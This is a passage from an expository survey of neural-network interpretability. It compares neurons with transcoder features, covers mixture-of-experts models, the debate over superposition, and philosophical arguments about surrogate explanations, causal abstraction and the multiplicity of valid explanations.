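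Next they compared Jacobians, which describe how outputs respond to small changes in inputs. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Still, the other features added almost nothing, even though they make up most of the dictionary.

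Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a TopK transcoder again from a different random start:

| Features in the dictionary | Features found in both runs | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

The largest dictionary had about 30 times as many features as the smallest but only about twice as many repeatable ones. Its count of repeatable features is close to 20,480, the number of poles in the layer. Many of its other features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

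JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that reappeared in a second run, and at most a fifth of those were neuron features. Most of its active features had also moved far from their starting directions. The claim that only neuron features are stable therefore holds, at best, for one way of training transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other repeatable features.

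Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, each responding to numbers at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a published transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the neurons.

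Of those features, 63 closely matched the neurons' output directions. The researchers consider the other 24 artifacts of training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the other 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone. They may be backups for the same information rather than artifacts.

### Where a dictionary still helps

Single transcoder features are much better than single neurons at representing specific two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases and looked for the single unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each one. The passage that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and never for neurons. But a probe using eight neurons detected phrases with an AUC of about 0.98,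 so the neurons did represent the phrases, spread over several units.

The result also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one, although the two detected phrases about equally well.

Neurons generally work less well as units of explanation in early layers. Neuron features made up no more than a third of the early-layer nodes in attribution graphs, which suggests that these layers spread more of their computation over many neurons. The Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons when both used 10 to 100 active units per token, though the TopK transcoders did not.

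Neurons did better on the 113 detection tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test SAEs. With one unit per task in Gemma 3 4B, the neuron beat the transcoder feature on 70 tasks, lost on 18 and roughly tied on 25. Both the neuron and transcoder scores are somewhat inflated, because Shabalin and Piotrowski used the test data to choose the best layer. The phrase experiment also shows that a unit can detect a concept without being specific to it.

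Sometimes a transcoder makes a group of neurons easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many colour words, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". None means "red" by itself. One transcoder had features whose most strongly activating passages were all about "red", and the decoder of one such feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons. The superposition hypothesis would predict this, but it is a single example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the combination.

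### Testing neurons inside experts

The most ambitious tests of neurons come from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and concern a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A typical layer computes

$$\text{MoE}(x) = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{e \in \text{top } k} p_e(x)\, E_e(x).$$

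The router scores every expert based on $x$, runs the $k$ highest-scoring experts, and weights their outputs by $p_e$. Many models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 routed experts per layer, each with 512 neurons, and uses eight of these experts per token. It therefore skips about 97% of its routed neurons before computing any of their activations.

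Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would become 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall by about 6%. This average can hide larger increases on rare or difficult text.

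The test also left the shared expert intact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. With all the neurons ranked together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% limit.

inneratom-ai applied that limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

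| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Whether this counts as becoming sparser depends on the purpose. A small share means that most neurons can be ignored on any given token, but a complete explanation must cover the rest, which number 286,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model. Circuits for a single behaviour can be much smaller, such as the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement.

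Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This grouping is more useful than one based on topic alone, because the model can use a neuron for the same purpose in two passages that look unrelated. However, the number of meanings assigned to a neuron then depends on how similar two uses must be to count as one mode.

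AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

In the first test, a language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. As with SAE features, random text makes this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one of every 1,000 ordinary passages, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. There would then be about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

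For the second test, the language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and put these simulated values in its place. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage. In a hypothetical case where removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that is reversible, 73% corresponds to 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, so it does not measure how well the descriptions explain the rest.

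The last test used new text written to activate the neuron. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, because a description that only fitted the known examples would probably fail. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, since a neuron with two uses could pass even if its description covered only one.

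### Is an expert a meaningful unit?

An expert is a natural candidate for a larger unit, because its neurons run together and the router's choices are easy to record. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how influence was distributed among experts in neuron attribution graphs for 23 prompts, using Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 routed experts per layer and uses eight per token. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when every expert has the same influence and approaches 1 when a single expert has all of it. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.62 when they divided each neuron's influence equally among the active experts. The top two experts in a layer usually accounted for more than half of all routed influence.

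In a few graphs for two Qwen models, the neurons in the dominant expert also seemed to share a theme. The researchers judged this by eye and call it preliminary. In most layers of the Gemma model, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined, so an explanation based only on the router's choices would miss much of what the layer does.

The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only French text to one expert, every neuron there will have French passages as its strongest examples, regardless of what other text its weights would respond to. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models, where neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. A description of such a neuron can still be accurate, because the neuron never runs on the other tokens,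 but it partly describes the router. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

Experts may help interpretability mainly by providing more neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide MLP in which every neuron outside the chosen experts is inactive. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that MLP would have 131,584 neurons, half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A model with so many neurons can have more specific ones. In the phrase experiment, the routed neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched the phrase 20.1% of the time, while those of Gemma 3 4B never did.

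A transcoder for such a layer would have enough features to give every neuron two, one for each pole. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one, it represented only 25.6% of the neurons. Initializing the features to the neurons' own directions raised this to 44.0%. They therefore advise against using transcoders of the usual size on mixture-of-experts models.

MoE-X, a language model from 2025, extends the idea of a very wide, sparse MLP by also making activations sparse within each expert and changing the router to favour experts whose activations would be sparsest. The MoE-X paper reports that the model predicted text better than GPT-2 and had units easier to interpret than SAE features. Like a weight-sparse transformer, it doesn't explain existing models.

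### The case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find some of the examples that persuaded researchers of the superposition hypothesis.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, made sense. Researchers thought the network was packing unrelated concepts together because it had too few neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture. After improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated concepts either. Their neurons represented broader concepts, with one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car. This is strong evidence against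 the shortage explanation for that network, because a shortage of neurons should have made the smaller versions harder to interpret.

Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Under the superposition hypothesis, later neurons should recover the car information from those neurons, but Cammarata found none that did.

The proposed alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron combined two unrelated concepts.

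In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Models and tools both changed after that, so the two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

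The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and that can be hard to decide. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by these almost unrelated inputs, but its output has one simple job, which is to make the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This estimate does not count neurons that add different concepts on different occasions.

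The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata says weaker activations usually occur on related subjects, such as other voyages and steam engines for a neuron about the *Titanic*. Shabalin and Piotrowski's readability test suggests weaker activations are often less coherent than that, or at least harder for a language model to recognise as one concept. As of late November, inneratom-ai was planning an independent test of the 90% estimate.

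Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlap between the directions of different concepts, so a network could still use it elsewhere even if every neuron had one meaning. For example, one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of only 2,560 numbers. At most 2,560 directions in that stream can be perpendicular to each other, so if the neurons represent more than 2,560 different concepts, some of those concepts must overlap there.

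In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where there is much more need for it, but thinks it would cause too much interference if the neurons used it too. On this view, Cammarata could be mostly right about neurons and SAEs could still be useful, since they are often trained on the residual stream. The neurons for "red" and the early-layer phrases still fit this view poorly, because each concept seems to be spread over several neurons.

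Neurons have proved useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled training examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

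Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried changing a model's behavior by editing its neurons. Gemma 3 27B often expresses distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers found 41 neurons that seemed related to this distress and multiplied their output weights by −4. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, while the model's scores on two standard question-answering tests stayed the same. The neurons influence how the model expresses distress, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the whole cause.

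For safety work, the most important objection concerns unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that make models behave strangely, or new patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. People need explanations most in such cases, because they can't easily predict from the prompt what the model will do. In the attribution graph for Haiku, error nodes hid how the model recognised a disguised request for malware. A graph built from neurons has no such gaps, but a neuron's description could still be wrong for text unlike the passages researchers used to write it.

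## Can a simplified model explain a system it does not match exactly?

Simplified explanations of neural networks are nearly always wrong somewhere. LIME replaces a curve with a straight line, transcoders leave part of an MLP's output unexplained, and circuits omit neurons that affect the answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such errors are unavoidable, and that courts, hospitals and other institutions should therefore use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain black boxes (models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow).

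### The argument against explaining black boxes

The argument has four steps:

1. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead and would not need the original.
2. A separate explanation is therefore useful only if it differs from the original, which makes it wrong for some inputs.
3. People can't be sure which explanations are wrong, so they can't trust the explanations or the model behind them.
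4. A readable model is usually just as accurate, so people should use that.

A perfect explanation can replace the original system only if it covers every input. The network $4\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals $6 - 2x$ for every $x$ above 1, so a straight line describes its outputs there exactly. That line cannot replace the network, because it gives the wrong outputs when $x$ is below 1.

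Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the original model can check whether they agree about a particular person, and ignore the surrogate if they don't. This limits Rudin's argument that people can't rely on an explanation that is right 90% of the time because it is wrong the other 10%. A more serious problem is that the check can't detect a surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason.

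Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a model that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

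The evidence for a readable alternative to COMPAS is strong. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

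However, this evidence mostly concerns tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and number of arrests. For images, Rudin claims only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. For language models, the closest equivalent is weight-sparse training, which needs far more compute for the same ability. Rudin's proposed rule allows for this, since it would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate readable model exists. The argument is persuasive for bail and perhaps for credit, but it doesn't help someone who must explain a current language model.

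### Science with false models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that surrogate models work differently from the original system and sometimes give different outputs. But Fleisher argues that they can still provide substantial understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealizations.

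The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation accounts for the molecules' volume and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 77 °C in a 25-litre container, the pressures given by the two equations differ by about 0.3%. In a 0.1-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about twice the pressure that the van der Waals equation does. Physicists can use the simpler law safely because they know roughly where it becomes inaccurate.

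Fleisher's other example is a model that is further from the truth. A vampire bat that fails to find food may receive regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model falsely assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and encounters between only two bats at a time. These assumptions remove other influences, which makes it easier to see how returning favours can benefit each bat in the long run.

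On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal pattern and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it can have exceptions. Someone who knows that the network above has a slope of −2 around $x = 2$ understands something about it, because they know that lowering $x$ there will raise the output.

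Fleisher's reply therefore defeats the claim that an inaccurate surrogate can never provide understanding. It doesn't show that any particular surrogate does.

### Which details can an explanation leave out?

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) compares the ideal gas law with a less successful idealization. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it.

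Both models are false, but only the Dutch model's distortion affected the answer people were looking for. Sullivan applies the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law by starting from a more accurate equation and showing that the terms for interactions between molecules become negligible at low pressure. The 5-kilometre limit might have been harmless in a study of pollution right beside a motorway, but it mattered in a dispute over how much pollution comes from farms and how much from roads.

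Sullivan suggests several ways to turn this rule into a test for explanations of AI. The simplest is to require the surrogate and the original to give the same output for every input, which LIME and SHAP do not achieve. A more specific test looks at the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Let $b$ be the original model, $X$ the full set of inputs and $I$ the supposedly irrelevant ones. Then

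$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I .$$

Removing any combination of the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged. If either "fished" or "muddy" alone is enough to produce "river", an explanation that omits both words would fail this test, because the test also removes inputs together. An explanation that mentions only one of the two words would pass.

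Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test directly, but cited work by Slack and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP explanations failed to identify the input that mattered most. This suggests that the methods can't be relied on to pass. The test also requires removing an input, so, like SHAP, it depends on which values are chosen to replace that input.

The same rule applies to explanations of a network's internal steps. Keeping attention fixed mattered little when researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, but it left out what they wanted to know about the multiple-choice question.

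Fleisher describes link uncertainty, an idea from Sullivan's earlier work, as not knowing how a model's components correspond to features of the world. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the equipment. A doctor could get a correct explanation that the network relied on this word and still learn nothing about the disease. High fidelity doesn't help with this problem, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed.

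### Comparing interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal way to check whether the details missing from a simple model make a difference. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, which have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

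The definition needs two translations. One, $\tau$, converts the state of the network $L$ into a state of the simple model $H$. The other, $\omega$, converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. For every intervention $i$ that has a translation, the simple model must satisfy

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the network after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

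For example, a tiny network can detect whether a number $x$ is more than 3 away from zero. It has two neurons, $n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $n_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and outputs "yes" if $n_1 + n_2 - 3$ is positive. The simplified model has three variables: the number $X$, its absolute value $M = |X|$, and the answer $Y$, which is "yes" if $M$ is greater than 3. To translate the network into this model, we set $M = n_1 + n_2$ and leave the number and the answer unchanged.

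If $x = 2$, the neurons are $(2, 0)$ and the answer is "no". We now change the neurons to $(0, 5)$, the values they would have for $x = -5$:

- **Intervene, then translate.** The network computes $0 + 5 - 3 = 2$ and answers "yes". This translates to $X = 2$, $M = 5$ and $Y$ = "yes".
- **Translate, then intervene.** The change to the neurons translates to setting $M$ to 5. With $X = 2$ and $M = 5$, the simple model also gives "yes".

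The results agree, and they would for any other values of the two neurons. A rival model could also compute $M$ but never use it, and determine $Y$ directly from $X$. It would give the right answer for every number, so its fidelity would be perfect. But setting $M$ to 5 while $X$ is 2 would leave its answer at "no", so it would fail the test.

The successful model discards the number's sign, since $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$ both become $M = 5$. This is harmless because, by the equation, the network's answer depends only on the sum.

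Real networks rarely match a simple model this exactly. Suppose the second neuron has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. For −3.2, the simple model still outputs "yes", but the network outputs "no" because $0.9 \times 3.2 = 2.88$, which is below the limit of 3. A more complicated model, with a limit of 3 for positive numbers and about 3.33 for negative ones, could match the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the simpler, slightly wrong model may still be the better explanation. For instance, further training might correct the network's error, and the simpler model would then predict its later behaviour better. The simpler model also lets us call the output for −3.2 a mistake, whereas in the exact model it is part of the rule.

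Researchers usually intervene by copying activations from one input to another, as in the change from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Researchers also have to find the translation. Geiger and Icard studied this problem in earlier work with other researchers, using networks that decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, "same" or "different". For example, a pair of circles matches a pair of stars because both pairs are "same". The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not match these intermediate results to separate groups of neurons, but after rotating the space of activations, they could match each result to a set of directions across many neurons.

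### Translations that can find anything

Researchers who allow rotations could also allow curved or more complicated translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted translation can perfectly match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that the network's layers never lose information about the input and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.

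A sufficiently complicated translation between the network's activations and an algorithm's variables can do the computation itself. If every input produces different activations, the translation can identify the input and work out what any algorithm's variables should be. After an intervention changes those variables, it can convert the new values into whatever activations make the network give the required answer.

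Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm they tested first checks the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. With a complicated translation, the algorithm matched untrained models with 100% accuracy, even though these models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

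The accuracy of linear translations, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. This is a reason to prefer them, but it doesn't prove that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store information in other ways. Searching only for linear translations could therefore miss a real mechanism, but allowing any translation makes success meaningless. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between these risks.

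Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still call such a match an implementation, because it gives researchers a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above should also succeed with arrows, if the child can tell up from down.

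Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard. When they trained a complicated translation on one set of names, it had low accuracy on another. In contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict whether a model would answer new versions of a question correctly. For example, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers should do so in both Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

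Researchers can't test the translation on new cases if they have already fitted it to every relevant case. Comparing the result with one from an untrained network is then more useful, for the same reason that sparse autoencoders need partly random autoencoders as a baseline. If a method finds the algorithm equally well in random weights, finding it in the trained network is no evidence that training put it there.

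### Several explanations for one network

Even with stricter rules, more than one explanation can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR. They searched in two ways:

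- **Circuit first.** They tried every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps perfectly under interventions.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. The two algorithms could not both be complete explanations, since they compute XOR through different steps. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another is to check each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

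As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. A perfect circuit remains perfect if we add a connection that makes no difference, so some of the 85 circuits may be almost the same. A network may also compute something twice, so two circuits in different places can both be real.

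Many of the interpretations probably come from treating every neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes AND if we read only 2 as "true", and OR if we read both 1 and 2 as "true". Both labels fit, but a better description is that the neuron counts the ones.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from any added noise, so there is little data to rule out explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Large language models do far more than four tasks, which might narrow the possibilities further, but their size also allows more explanations. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

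Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not leave just one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring explanations to cover all of the network's states or include a causal justification for whatever they leave out. Another option is to accept several explanations if each makes good predictions. Physicists do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

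Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related problem. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the activations. An SAE can represent it with one feature of strength 2, or with two features that have the same direction and strengths of 1.2 and 0.8. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same standard sparsity penalty, so the training loss doesn't favour either one. Penalizing the number of active features would favour the single feature, but it would also favour absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs.

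Whether several explanations are a problem depends on who needs them. An engineer who wants to stop a model from closing brackets wrongly can use any explanation that leads to a successful fix. But when someone is refused a loan, Fleisher argues, telling them their income was too low justifies the decision only if income really was the reason. If several explanations pass the same tests, the lender can choose the most flattering one, a practice Sullivan calls explanation hacking. Requiring lenders to choose their method and its settings in advance would make this harder, but it would not show that the resulting explanation was true.
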